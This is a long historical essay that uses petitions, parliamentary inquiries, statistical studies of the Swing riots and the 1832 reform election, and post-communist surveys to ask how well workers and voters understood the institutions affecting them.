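One guess is that the witness averaged several foods, including cheap ones such as potatoes, and that Maxwell or the reporter then called the whole amount flour. The Bolton figures still show a 62% fall in the flour a week's wage could buy, so the weaver's point holds despite the mistake.

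The sum shows that he understood something about causes. Flour had become cheaper, so he could show that the trouble lay in his wage and not in the price of bread, which many people in his position would have blamed. But he could not learn from the sum why his wage had fallen or who was responsible.

The committee offered five causes: machinery, war taxes, currency changes that made taxes heavier, exports of British yarn to foreign weavers, and competition arising from low profits. It then recommended a minimum wage. Charles Poulett Thomson, the President of the Board of Trade, asked how a minimum wage could remedy any of them. This was a fair question about the first four, but the fifth was close to what the weavers had described since 1808, and a legal minimum would at least have been aimed at it.

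John Fielden, a cotton manufacturer and member of Parliament, had drafted the bill. According to the text in *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands*, parish officers would have reported the rates paid by the largest manufacturers, who together made half of each kind of cloth. The government would then have calculated the minimum rate from the average paid by the better payers among them. The bill would therefore have raised rates to what leading firms already paid, rather than to a level invented by the state. William Williams complained that the minister was opposing a bill he had not read.

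John Bowring made the best case against fixing weavers' pay by law. He argued that if the legal rate were 10 shillings and a starving weaver could find work only at 9, he would take the 9. Bowring said that manufacturers in Coventry had abandoned an agreed list of prices within a week, and he concluded that no law could compel employers to pay an agreed price. The Belfast weavers had told the committee much the same about their own voluntary agreements, but they concluded that the law must compel employers to pay.

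The Commons voted 129 to 41 against letting Maxwell introduce the bill. Thomson said that the weavers he had talked to always listened, or admitted their mistake, once he put the matter fairly to them, but they may have been agreeable partly because he was a cabinet minister.

The committee's evidence has its own bias. Lord Dudley Stuart, a supporter, told the House that only two of its many witnesses had opposed the principle of the bill. That could mean the trade was nearly unanimous or the bill's supporters had picked the witnesses. Thomson complained that the questions were too long and the answers too short, as one would expect if members were suggesting answers to witnesses. Michael Sadler's committee on factory children had done something similar in 1832. Del Col, introducing *The Sadler Committee Report*, notes that Sadler's questions were often leading because he knew what he wanted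 his witnesses to bring out. The record of the 1835 debate is also incomplete, because the reporter could not hear the long speech by Fielden, the bill's author.

A royal commission then studied the weavers from 1837 to 1841. It sent assistant commissioners around the country, and they produced better figures than the committee had. J. C. Symons counted 51,060 looms in southern Scotland alone (Murray 1976, *A Social History of the Scottish Handloom Weavers, 1790–1850*). One of the commission's leading members was Nassau Senior, an economist who had helped write the report behind the new Poor Law. The commission concluded that there were too many weavers for the work available and that Parliament could not usefully fix their wages. The sympathetic members of Parliament who questioned weavers for the earlier committee had supported a wage law. Historians can use both inquiries for what weavers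 earned and what they told their questioners, but the conclusions depended heavily on who was in charge.

### Petitioning without a vote

Most weavers could not vote, but they could sign a petition, and so could everybody else. Miller reports in *A Nation of Petitioners* that the Commons received about a million public petitions between 1780 and 1918. More than 950,000 of them date from 1833 or later. These concerned more than 33,000 issues and carried almost 165 million signatures, or about 170 each. There were fewer signers than signatures, since many people signed repeatedly and the United Kingdom's population never reached a third of 165 million. Even so, far more people signed petitions than voted.

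As more people signed petitions, each petition mattered less in the Commons. Members could once start a debate by presenting a petition, but new procedures largely stopped this from 1833. The Commons set up a committee to count and classify petitions in the same year, so reliable figures begin just when petitions became less likely to be debated.

A signature is also weak evidence of understanding. Some people signed because a neighbour asked them to, and the drafter usually had more schooling than the signers. Huzzey and Miller (2020), in *Petitions, Parliament and Political Culture*, stress that every British subject had the right to petition, but accept that middle-class campaigners had more money and better connections. The weavers' petitions are better evidence than most, because the weavers also had to defend their case under questioning.

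Chartism, the movement for democratic reform that began in the late 1830s, produced the largest petitions. The Chartists wanted votes for all men, secret ballots, annual elections, equal constituencies, pay for members of Parliament, and an end to the property qualification for members. Their first petition, in 1839, was almost three miles long and had 1,280,000 signatures. Where organizers counted the sexes separately, women made up as much as a quarter of the signers. The Commons refused to consider the petition by 235 votes to 46, according to UK Parliament's *1839 Chartist Petition*. A second petition in 1842 had 3.3 million signatures, more than three times the number of voters, and lost by 287 to 49. In 1848 the Chartist leader Feargus O'Connor claimed 5.75 million signatures for a third. Officials counted for three days and found just under 2 million, UK Parliament reports. The Commons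 later voted against the demands by 222 to 17. By 1918 Parliament had granted all of them except annual elections.

The millions of people who signed the Chartist petition may have understood how Parliament worked. One Chartist claimed that nobody who signed had ever thought Parliament would grant the Charter, and History of Parliament's *The 1842 Chartist Petition* (2018) quotes O'Connor as saying that a million petitions would not dislodge a troop of dragoons. One supporter cannot speak for three million signers, and a losing side has reason to say that it never expected to win. But Miller gives a reason why people who expected to lose might sign anyway. Collecting names gave organizers an excuse to knock on doors, hold meetings and recruit. On this view, the signers knew that Parliament would refuse them and used the petition to build a movement that might force it to agree.

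### What newspapers, unions and inspectors added

A weaver could know what he and his neighbour were paid, but he needed news from other towns to find out whether his trouble was widespread. Until 1836, a stamp duty of 4 pence a copy brought the usual price of a legal newspaper to about 7 pence, well over half a day's pay for a weaver earning 5 shillings and 6 pence a week.

Radical printers refused to pay the newspaper stamp duty. Henry Hetherington sold the *Poor Man's Guardian* unstamped for a penny from 1831, and magistrates jailed hundreds of people for selling papers like it. Parliament cut the duty to a penny in 1836. The *Northern Star*, a Chartist paper founded in 1837, was soon selling tens of thousands of copies a week, and people read it aloud in pubs and workshops to those who could not read. A weaver in Bolton could now learn about strikes, meetings and wages in Paisley or Nottingham.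 If weavers there were losing pay in the same way, he had good reason to doubt that his master's greed was the whole explanation.

Newspapers also circulated theories, and a clear theory could still be wrong. In 1823 one member of Parliament praised a piece on machinery by the journalist William Cobbett, which had sold widely in the manufacturing counties, and hoped it would change workers' opinions. David Ricardo, the most distinguished economist in the House, agreed that Cobbett had made the subject perfectly clear but was not altogether satisfied with the reasoning. He argued that machines threw people out of work, and that working people as a whole would lose if demand for labour did not grow to match. Ricardo still opposed any law against machines. But as Hansard reports the exchange, his view of the harm machines could do was closer to that of the Stockport weavers than to that of the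 member who presented their petition, who called some of their opinions erroneous.

Unions and local committees dealt with more practical knowledge, namely what a job should pay. In Paisley, manufacturers agreed in 1829 on minimum prices for a few common fabrics, as a standard for the rest. Weavers called at the shops of firms that tried to pay less. According to *Zwei Bücher zur socialen Geschichte Englands*, Paisley's provost (its mayor) and magistrates wrote in 1834 that one such price table, for trimmings, had given nearly universal satisfaction. But according to another local letter, which a member read to the Commons, nobody had collected new signatures in 1833, so the general table no longer existed "except in the public mind".

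Weavers outside the towns were worse off. According to Hansard, William Gillon told the House that when trade improved, pay rose by 12% for finer fabrics and for Glasgow weavers who dealt directly with their employers. It rose by no more than 6% in country places and not at all in remote Biggar. He blamed unprincipled manufacturers who exploited weavers who lacked early or accurate news. Many country weavers never saw their employers, and they lived too far apart to organize easily. But they also made coarser cloth, and Gillon was arguing the weavers' case, so lack of news may explain only part of the gap.

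Bowring, who had argued hard against the wage bill, wanted to give the weavers this information. He suggested a local tribunal that would publish tables of the prices employers generally paid, which he said would "instruct every body" and "coerce nobody". A weaver in Biggar could have learned from such a table that he was underpaid, but he would have had no way to make his employer pay more, and would have had to move to Glasgow to earn a better rate.

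Organizations also preserved records. In 1834 a weavers' witness could give the committee a copy of the 1808 petition, a list of the subscriptions that had paid for the campaign, and a letter from Belfast whose writer knew who still had the old books. Few individual weavers could have produced records of their trade going back twenty-six years.

Factory inspectors gathered facts that neither workers nor unions could easily get. After mill owners complained that Sadler's committee had heard only one side, the government sent out its own commission in 1833, and Parliament followed with a Factory Act. The act barred children under nine from most textile mills and limited the hours of older children. Four inspectors were to enforce it in some 3,000 mills, and they could enter a mill and question people on oath. They had to report to the Home Secretary, and Parliament published the reports.

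A child in a spinning mill knew how long she worked, but neither she nor her parents could find out how many other mills broke the law. An inspector could compare mills, and his reports provided evidence that came from neither the owners nor the short-time committees, which campaigned for a shorter working day.

Early enforcement was patchy. England had no civil registration of births until 1837, so a doctor had to certify that a child looked old enough to work. Some parents lied about their children's ages because they needed the wages. Magistrates, some of whom owned mills or had relatives who did, often imposed small fines. The inspectors reported these problems year after year, and Parliament tightened the law in 1844. The inspectors could do nothing for the handloom weavers, who worked at home, because the act covered only mills.

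### Whom the workers blamed

Historians have long disagreed about how well working people understood what was happening to them. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson argued that between 1780 and 1832 most of them came to see themselves as a class, with shared interests opposed to those of their employers and rulers. He thought they worked this out themselves, from experience and argument, in unions, reading groups and the radical press. *E. P. Thompson Britain and the French Revolution* (2024) notes the importance he gave to Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man*, whose success he thought set off the popular radicalism of 1792. If Thompson was right, workers got better at all three parts of understanding while their institutions were changing quickly.

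Gareth Stedman Jones challenged this view in a 1982 essay on the language of Chartism. He took the Chartists' words literally and found that they mostly blamed political corruption for economic misery. They said that landlords, fundholders and government placemen controlled Parliament and used it to tax and rob those who worked, and that employers could cheat workers because the law favoured employers. Radicals had talked like this since the 1770s, before there were many factories. It was a "vocabulary of political exclusion" (quoted in richardjohnbr, 2007, *Chartism question of interpretation 5*) that any excluded group could use. The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to much of the middle class and left most workers out, so the excluded now happened to be the working class, which made the old language sound new.

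Stedman Jones's argument could also explain why Chartism faded. In the 1840s Parliament limited working hours for women and repealed the Corn Laws, the duties that kept bread expensive. These reforms undermined the Chartists' case if it rested on the belief that a corrupt Parliament would never pass them, but they should have mattered less if Chartists were mainly angry about what employers did. However, trade also improved after 1842, which may have weakened the movement because hunger had always drawn many people to it.

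The weavers' papers don't fully fit either historian's account. In 1808 the weavers blamed competition among manufacturers, an economic explanation that has little to do with corruption. By 1835, according to Maxwell's summary of their petitions, they complained of bad masters and machinery but also of an alliance between the middle and wealthier classes. They pointed out that Parliament protected distillers from foreign spirits but not weavers from foreign silk. The Chartist petition of 1842 covered factory conditions, the Poor Law, church taxes and the Queen's income of £164 17s 10d a day, according to Spartacus Educational's *Chartist Petitions*.

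Even complaints about taxes could include economic reasoning. Maxwell argued that taxes on food encouraged manufacturers to replace people with machines. He reasoned that one person at a power loom did the work of three hand weavers, so the price of hand-woven cloth had to cover taxed food for three families rather than one, and the taxes made it more expensive by comparison. He probably exaggerated the effect, since the power loom would have displaced the handloom without the taxes. But he explained how a political decision could speed up an economic change, rather than only complaining about corruption.

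After three decades of refusals, the weavers also had good reason to talk more about Parliament. It had not cut their piece rates itself, but it had repealed the law under which magistrates could have raised them and then rejected one wage bill after another. Weavers could therefore blame Parliament for failing to stop the fall in wages without believing it had caused the fall. The petitions rarely separate the two charges, so a historian who counts complaints about Parliament will tend to overstate how many workers mistook it for the cause.

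The type of document also affects what workers seem to care about. People write to Parliament about what Parliament can change, so petitions will always make workers look preoccupied with politics, while union records will make them look preoccupied with employers. Huzzey and Miller point out that Thompson, who was looking for class feeling, found petitions unpromising because they were so deferential. But a weaver could sign himself a humble petitioner and picket a warehouse on the same day, so his tone towards the Commons is poor evidence of what he thought of his master.

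A better test would take people who addressed several audiences, such as weavers who petitioned, testified and also ran a union, and compare what they said to each. Murray finds that Scottish weavers both formed unions and supported the main political movements of the period, and he asks how far the two responses overlapped. This comparison isn't possible for most workers. Weavers who did not speak out left little trace, as did many of the women and children who worked beside them and many of the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the Swing riots of 1830. Both historians built their cases on people who wrote, spoke at meetings or led committees, and who were probably better informed than their neighbours.

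## What statistical studies of riots and reform add

Few farm labourers petitioned or testified, but courts and newspapers recorded where and when they rioted. The Swing riots, the largest rural unrest in nineteenth-century England, began in Kent in August 1830, peaked in late November and had mostly died down by March 1831. Labourers burned barns and ricks, broke threshing machines, demanded money and higher wages, and sent farmers threatening letters signed by an invented "Captain Swing". Economists have compared the locations of nearly 3,000 incidents with data on machines, soils, fairs and election results. These comparisons are much better than petitions for showing where protest was likely, but economists have to infer what the protesters understood.

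### Machines and riots

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers had done it by hand through the winter and earned up to half of their winter income from it. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and women and boys could run it.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located the machines by searching 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements, in which owners offered farms with a machine or makers listed their customers, and added the machines named in official farm surveys. Their data cover 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of those without one.

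This comparison could understate or overstate the machines' effect. Farmers who feared trouble may have chosen not to buy a machine, which would hide part of its effect. Or some parishes may have had both more machines and more riots for another reason, such as large farms with many casual labourers. Caprettini and Voth therefore used an *instrument*, something that changes a parish's chance of having a machine but has no other connection with riots. It works rather like a lottery, in that if luck gives some parishes more machines and those parishes have more riots, the machines are probably the reason.

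The study used soil type as an instrument for the number of threshing machines. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. After allowing for differences such as population, parishes with only heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer known machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with none. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 6.4 extra riots per machine, while a direct comparison of parishes gives fewer than 0.4.

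The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is not literally accurate. The study counts about 600 machines, which at that rate would have caused more than 3,800 riots, but only about 3,000 took place. The margin of error is also wide, from about 3 to nearly 10. In addition, the advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements, so each known machine represents several others.

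The method also fails if soil affected riots other than through machines. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes with light and heavy soil had similar amounts of unrest before 1830 and similar shares of farm workers. This is fairly convincing evidence that machines caused riots, though wheat farms may have differed in ways the census did not record. Caprettini and Voth also lacked the data to account for discontent with the Poor Law.

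The link between machines and riots was stronger where enclosure had turned more common land, on which many labourers kept a cow or a few sheep, into private farmland. It was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns as in the other half. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because their instrument was too weak to use on the smaller groups of parishes. Aidt and Leon-Ablan (2021), in *The Interaction of Structural Factors and Diffusion in Social Unrest*, found that enclosed parishes did not have more riots overall, but that riots spread into them more easily from nearby.

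### How the news travelled

Aidt, Leon and Satchell (2021), in *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action*, studied 2,818 riots across 10,335 English parishes over 40 weeks. They compared each parish with itself in other weeks, so conditions that hardly changed in that time, such as soil and general poverty, could not explain the results. One riot within 10 kilometres of a parish, about as far as a labourer would usually walk, raised the expected number of riots there in the following week by 0.0029, more than half the weekly parish average of 0.0054.

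Fairs also spread the riots, but mainly when a riot had happened nearby. In Norwich, people at the fair on 27 November 1830 seem to have passed on the news that local authorities had made concessions, and two days later riots broke out in several parishes around the city.

Being close to a coach stop or to a town that published a newspaper made no detectable difference. The newspaper test is rough, since a blacksmith could read a paper aloud far from where it was printed. But most farm labourers could not read, so they plausibly learned about the riots mainly from people they met.

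Aidt and colleagues used petitions as a proxy for local organizers, whom they could not observe directly. They assumed that if a parish had petitioned Parliament about slavery, Catholic rights or parliamentary reform, somebody there knew how to organize. Riots spread more easily into those parishes. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found that riots also spread more easily into parishes with more craftsmen, traders and professionals, but found no sign that such people set off riots where there were none nearby. These people may have been intermediaries of a kind, though we cannot tell from the data whether they explained anything to their neighbours or only got them to take part.

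### What a broken machine tells us

Labourers who broke threshing machines were probably right that the machines were a cause of their lost work. In Caprettini and Voth's data, winter unemployment was higher where machines had spread, while summer unemployment was about the same. But this cause was easy to identify, because the machine stood in a barn in the parish and everybody knew who owned the barn.

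Rioters could be right about the machine without understanding how the Poor Law, enclosure or Parliament affected their wages. For example, machines had a stronger effect on rioting in enclosed parishes. A labourer with no cow on the common depended more on his winter wages, so he had more reason to riot when he lost them, even if he had never connected his poverty with an enclosure that took place before he was born. We therefore cannot tell from the figures how many rioters blamed enclosure.

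Nor does the absence of a riot show that people did not understand their institutions. About three-quarters of the parishes with a known machine had no riot. Labourers near manufacturing towns probably rioted less because they could work there, not because they understood less. Fear also deterred riots. Aidt and colleagues found fewer riots in a parish the week after arrests there. The wave rose and collapsed within months. People's understanding of the Poor Law is unlikely to have changed that fast, so the timing of the riots must mostly reflect hunger, the season, the example of neighbours and the risk of punishment.

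The rioters' demands are better evidence. Besides higher wages and more work, they wanted parishes to stop mixing poor relief with wages. Under the old Poor Law, many parishes topped up low pay out of local taxes, which allowed farmers to pay less. Labourers who objected had noticed how a rule about relief affected the wages they were offered. Some crowds also pressed the parson to lower his tithe, a tax on farm produce, so that farmers could afford better wages. This demand traced low wages further back, to a charge on employers, but the farmers paid the tithe and had their own reasons to encourage the idea.

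It is hard to know how many rioters shared this reasoning. Craftsmen and traders made up about 16% of the arrested rioters whose occupations we know, and many of them could read, so they may have worded demands that others supported. Researchers could compare the demands in each parish with that parish's system of poor relief. If labourers objected to wage subsidies mainly in parishes that paid them, they probably understood the rule they lived under, but if they made the same demand everywhere, they may have copied it from neighbouring villages.

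### Whether the riots helped to win reform

At most 3% of the English population could vote in 1830, and farm labourers could not. Yet Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, argue that the riots helped to bring about the Reform Act of 1832. In March 1831 the Commons passed an early version of the reform bill by 302 votes to 301. The government then called an election that was in effect a referendum on the bill. The Whigs, who supported it, and their few Radical allies raised their average share of the seats in English constituencies from 42.9% to 56.6%.

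Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 constituencies. After controlling for earlier results, they found that each extra riot was associated with a 0.47-percentage-point rise in the Whig share. The average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, which corresponds to a rise of about 4.5 points. That is a third of the total rise, although Aidt and Franck put it at about half. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them, so they probably did not just happen in places that already favoured the Whigs.

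Aidt and Franck also used travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began, as an instrument. This gave an estimate of about 2.5 points per riot, or 24 points for the average constituency, far more than the Whigs gained. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, attributes the gap between the two estimates to the assumption that each extra riot had the same effect everywhere. He concludes that the evidence does not support the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing reform. The riots may still have had a modest effect on voters.

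Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from voters, if voters reacted at all. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize* (Aidt and Franck, 2019), a study of the one-vote majority of March 1831, found that violence in towns had some influence on how members voted but violence in the countryside did not. Peaceful campaigning also influenced their votes.

The argument about the election also depends on who organized the riots. If reformers did, riots would have clustered where reform was already popular. This is a real worry, given the finding that riots spread more easily into petitioning parishes. But when Aidt and Franck controlled for petitions for and against reform, the estimated effect of the riots did not shrink.

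If this account is right, voters who saw riots nearby feared that radicals would recruit the labourers for a revolution, and they backed a limited reform to prevent it. The labourers, who had mostly asked for work and better pay, would then have influenced an election through voters who misread them. The resulting act did not give the labourers the vote. Parliament did act against wage subsidies in 1834, but it did so by restricting relief for the able-bodied to the workhouse, which the rioters presumably did not want.

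### Thirty years of falling pay

The handloom weavers had much longer than the farm labourers to work out what was happening to them. According to figures collected in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024), the weavers' average weekly pay fell from 20 shillings in 1806 to 8 shillings and 3 pence in 1820, and to 6 shillings and 3 pence in 1830. Adjusted for prices, it more than halved between 1806 and 1820. Workers in cotton factories earned about 10 shillings a week in both 1806 and 1820, and their real wages rose little until about 1850. The weavers' figures are estimates, because employers paid by the piece and many weavers worked longer hours as the rates fell.

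Acemoglu and Johnson also explain why a weaver's weekly wage in 1797 supposedly bought 281 pounds of flour. That figure is the average of four weights from the committee of 1835, which had worked out that a week's pay would buy 100 pounds of flour, 142 of oatmeal, 826 of potatoes or 55 of meat.

Piece rates had been falling since about 1800, well before power looms spread, which fits the weavers' petition of 1808. The looms became a more serious threat later, numbering 14,150 by 1820. Even David Ricardo took time to see the danger. He told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, then changed his mind in print in 1821. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, but nobody has found when it did.

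They argue that workers share in the gains from new machines only if the economy also creates enough new work and the workers have the power to claim a share. Most weavers had no vote, and the law barred them from bargaining together, while mill owners could agree not to hire workers who had left another mill.

But lack of power cannot be the whole explanation. Weavers had no more political power in the 1790s than they did later, yet some earned 40 shillings a week then because spinning machines had made yarn cheap and employers needed people to weave it. Parliament legalized unions in 1824, but weavers' pay kept falling. Demand for their work probably explains most of the rise and fall in their pay, though more bargaining power might have slowed the fall or shared the losses differently.

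The number of weavers grew from 184,000 in 1806 to about 240,000 in 1820, while their pay collapsed. This does not necessarily mean that they misunderstood their situation, because even a weaver who understood the trade well might have had nowhere better to go. Weaving was easy to learn, and power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, many of them women and children, whom owners could pay less. Some weavers also preferred to work at home and choose their own hours, even for less money.

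## What opinion surveys found after the fall of communism

Nobody surveyed the handloom weavers or farm labourers, so historians have to infer what they understood from petitions and broken machines. After communism fell, researchers could ask people directly, and they interviewed random samples, which include people who never sign a petition or join a riot. They also repeated some questions for years, so they could see how the answers changed as people got used to the new institutions.

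The surveys measured knowledge, trust and approval, which are easy to confuse. A Russian who lost her savings to inflation in 1992 might know exactly what had happened to them, distrust the government because of it, and still approve of private shops. This report counts only knowledge as understanding. Most surveys asked about trust or approval, so we often have to infer what people knew from how they felt.

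### What people knew at the start

*Popular Attitudes toward Free Markets* (Shiller, Boycko and Korobov, 1991) reports a telephone survey that asked random samples of people in Moscow and New York the same questions in May 1990, when the Soviet economy was still largely planned. The Muscovites were somewhat less willing to solve personal problems with money and felt less warmly about business, but otherwise the two groups were much alike. The Muscovites were no more likely to think that price increases were unfair, and the two groups differed little in how well they understood markets. For example, 90% of the Muscovites and 86% of the New Yorkers agreed that people work better if their pay depends on the quantity and quality of their work.

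Muscovites had good reason to understand incentives, since many of them had jobs where it made little difference how hard they worked. They also lived in the capital, so they were probably better informed than most Soviet citizens. But someone can understand incentives without knowing what a shareholder is entitled to or what happens when a bank fails. *Believe but Verify?* (Austin, Kosyaeva and Wilcox, 2005) reports that when another early survey asked people to complete a sentence beginning "A market economy would produce", 40% had no answer. People probably started with an ordinary grasp of economics and very little idea of the particular institutions they were about to get, since most of those institutions had not been designed yet.

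People can also look ignorant when they are reacting sensibly to their circumstances. Families in communist countries kept more goods at home than Western families because the shops might be empty the next day. In *Hunting for Homo Sovieticus* (Shiller, Boycko and Korobov 1992), the same researchers used 2,670 interviews in Russia, Ukraine, the United States, Japan and the two parts of Germany to try to separate people's attitudes from their situations. They asked some people about their actual situation, such as whether they expected the government to take away the benefits of their hard work. They also described imaginary situations in full and asked people what they would do, so that any difference between countries had to come from attitudes.

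The attempted coup of August 1991 interrupted a survey in Ukraine. The researchers repeated the questions four months later, reasoning that deep attitudes could not have changed so quickly. They admitted that it was sometimes unclear whether a question measured people's attitudes or the circumstances they faced. The distinction is still useful. For example, a Ukrainian who did not start a business because she expected officials to seize the profits may have understood both markets and her government well.

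### How long learning took

East Germans suddenly had to learn a new economy when their country joined West Germany in 1990. *System Change, Learning and Public Opinion about the Economy* (Anderson and O'Conner, 2000) compared East Germans' views of the economy between 1991 and 1995 with economic statistics for the same years. As people gained experience, their views came to match the actual trends within five years.

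Five years is probably close to the shortest learning time one could hope for. East Germans took over a complete set of laws, parties and courts that had worked in West Germany for forty years, and many had long watched West German television. What they had to learn was also fairly easy, because people can notice rising unemployment without knowing its cause.

Habits that depended on less familiar institutions took longer to change. *Adapting to Capitalism* (FREE Policy Briefs, 2013) found that former East and West Germans differed most in how likely they were to buy private insurance in 1995, the first year of the data. The gap then narrowed steadily over ten years, so East Germans were still adjusting about fifteen years after unification. The government was also cutting public insurance in these years, which gave everyone a new reason to buy private cover, but that alone would not explain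 why easterners and westerners became more alike.

People can also learn very quickly. Austin and colleagues ran a simple market in Russian university classrooms, in which students traded for four rounds. Before the last round, students said how likely they thought it was that economic theory would correctly predict the price, the number of trades and the total profit. Women, the children of Orthodox parents and the children of entrepreneurs were more sceptical than other students at first, but became less so after seeing the results. Students who had attended general secondary schools stayed relatively sceptical. These changes took only one class, but a classroom market is far simpler than a real one, and students see the result within the hour.

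Voters can punish a government for a bad economy only if they believe it was at least partly responsible. In *A Developmental Model of Heterogeneous Economic Voting in New Democracies*, Duch (2001) used a 1997 Hungarian survey and checked the results against a Polish survey from the same year. People were more likely to vote based on the economy if they understood democratic institutions better and trusted them more. Duch argues that this kind of voting develops as knowledge and trust spread. His data show that less informed people were still less likely to vote this way seven years after Hungary's first free election, but they do not show how fast anyone learned, because he compared different people in a single year.

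Trust complicates this result, because a Hungarian who thought all politicians ignored people like her had little reason to replace those in office with others, however well she understood the economy. Other researchers rate voters more highly. LSE's *Why voters in emerging democracies are more reliable than we thought* (2018) reports that people in new democracies have high hopes of prosperity and turn against the government when the economy does badly.

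It also matters whom voters blame. *Regional Economic Voting* (Tucker, 2005) compared regions across 20 national elections in Russia, Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic. It found stronger evidence that parties linked to the communist past did better in poor regions, whoever was governing, than that governing parties did worse there. This suggests that voters blamed the reforms more than whoever was in office. Governments came and went while the reforms continued, so voting for the old communists in poor regions was a reasonable way to object to the reforms and does not look like confusion.

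### Learning not to waste a vote

Election results offer a test of learning that does not rely on survey answers. In a district that elects one member, a vote for a candidate who finishes third or lower is considered wasted because it had almost no chance of affecting who won. Experienced voters avoid this by switching to a candidate who can win. Tavits and Annus (2006), in *Learning to make votes count*, found that wasted votes fell over time in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, even after accounting for the electoral system, the number of competing lists, the share of votes a party needed to enter parliament, and the leading list's vote.

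Roussias (2021), in *The Evolution of New Party Systems*, did the same for 25 new democracies around the world, using district results. On average, 23.5% of votes were wasted in the first election and 17.3% in the fourth, compared with 8% to 10% in old democracies. After controlling for other factors, he estimated that this share fell by about 3 percentage points per election. At that rate, with an election every four years, voters in a typical new democracy would need about twenty years to catch up with those in old ones.

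The average hides very different paths, as these percentages of wasted votes from Roussias's data show:

| Country | 1st election | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 48.9 | 53.7 | 46.2 | 37.6 | – |
| Hungary (first round) | 26.9 | 26.7 | 18.4 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Czech Republic | 16.2 | 18.3 | 8.8 | 8.2 | – |
| Lithuania | 17.1 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 31.9 | – |
| Latvia | 8.8 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 7.5 |

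The countries had different electoral systems, so it is safer to compare each country with itself over time than with its neighbours. Hungarians made no progress in reducing wasted votes between 1990 and 1994 but had nearly eliminated them by 2002. Russians were still wasting more than a third of their votes in 2003, and Lithuanians wasted more in their fourth election than in their first. The average drops to 11.1% in the fifth election, but this overstates the improvement because the data include no fifth election for Russia or Lithuania, which had two of the worst records.

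A likely reason for the difference is that Hungarians could learn more from the previous election. Most of their main parties survived from one election to the next, so the last result was a good guide to who could win. In Russia, parties appeared and disappeared between elections, and many candidates ran as independents. A Russian who paid close attention in 1995 could find that much of what she had learned was out of date by 1999. This supports the argument that people catch up with changes to an institution only when it then stays stable for long enough.

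Part of the improvement came from changes in the parties. Weak parties merge or give up, so people can no longer waste votes on them. Some people also vote for a party with no hope of a seat as a protest. Roussias could not separate these votes from mistakes, though he points out that a protest vote for a small party with a real chance of a seat isn't wasted.

Earlier experience of democracy may also have helped. *Forgetting to Make Votes Count* (Lago and Martinez i Coma, 2012) studied 22 first elections in new democracies and found fewer wasted votes in countries that had been democratic before. In much of Eastern Europe the previous democracy had ended around the Second World War or earlier, so few voters in 1990 had ever voted in it. Voters may have learned from their parents or from revived parties, or the countries with a democratic past may have had other advantages.

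People seem to have learned faster when they found out sooner that they were wrong. The students saw the result of their market in one class. East Germans saw the new prices and heard about layoffs every week. Voters had to wait about four years for each lesson, and someone who buys the wrong insurance may not find out until her house floods. By the same reasoning, Russians could have held shares for a decade in a firm that paid no dividend and published no honest accounts, and learned very little.

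### Blame, distrust and influence

The longest series of surveys on Russian opinion of the new order is the New Russia Barometer, which the political scientist Richard Rose launched in January 1992. Interviewers from what is now the Levada Center, a Russian polling organization, questioned 1,600 to 2,000 people in each survey, according to the Centre for the Study of Public Policy's *New Russia Barometer*. Twenty surveys had been completed by 2012. In one of the early ones, interviewers contacted 2,770 people and completed 1,998 interviews, a response rate of 72.1%. According to the Levada Center's *Institutional trust* (2018), a figure near 50% can be off by up to 3.4 points with a sample of 1,600, so small changes from year to year may only reflect sampling error.

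Before the 1996 presidential election, Rose found that Russians blamed the country's problems on the rulers who were constitutionally responsible for them, not on remote forces. This is unusually direct evidence about attribution, and it is the opposite of what we would expect from theories that stress the distance between decisions and the people they affect. But Yeltsin had freed prices by decree, and the 1993 constitution gave the president most of the power, so Russians did not have to follow a long chain of firms and agencies to find somebody to blame. They could be right about who was responsible while knowing little about why factories were closing, which is consistent with Caputo's distinction between responsibility and decisional scrutability.

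Russians knew whom to blame but had no good way to act on that knowledge. Large majorities wanted Yeltsin to leave office, yet he won the election that July. The main television channels had supported him during the campaign, and his opponent in the final round was a Communist. Rose had found earlier that most Russians had not yet decided which candidate would be the lesser evil. Many people voted for Yeltsin without approving of his record.

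The Barometer also asked how much influence "people like yourself" could have on the government, with answers from "a lot" to "no influence", and whether the government treated them equally and fairly. Russians generally agreed that they had gained freedom of speech and religion and the freedom to stay out of politics. Far fewer thought that ordinary people had gained influence over the government, and many thought it treated them less fairly than the Soviet government had. They distinguished between freedoms they had really gained and influence they had good reason to doubt, whereas people who were merely angry or nostalgic would probably have marked everything down.

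Many Russians responded by relying on themselves. In July 1991, 66% said they relied mostly on their own abilities and 19% on support from society and the government, according to Levada Center's *The participant in the policy* (2016). By May 1999 the figures were 81% and 10%. In a separate series of eight surveys, between 55% and 66% favoured relying only on oneself and avoiding contact with the authorities. People who avoid officials rarely appeal against their decisions, even if they understand how an appeal works. Avoiding officials might also have been sensible in a country where they could ignore an appeal.

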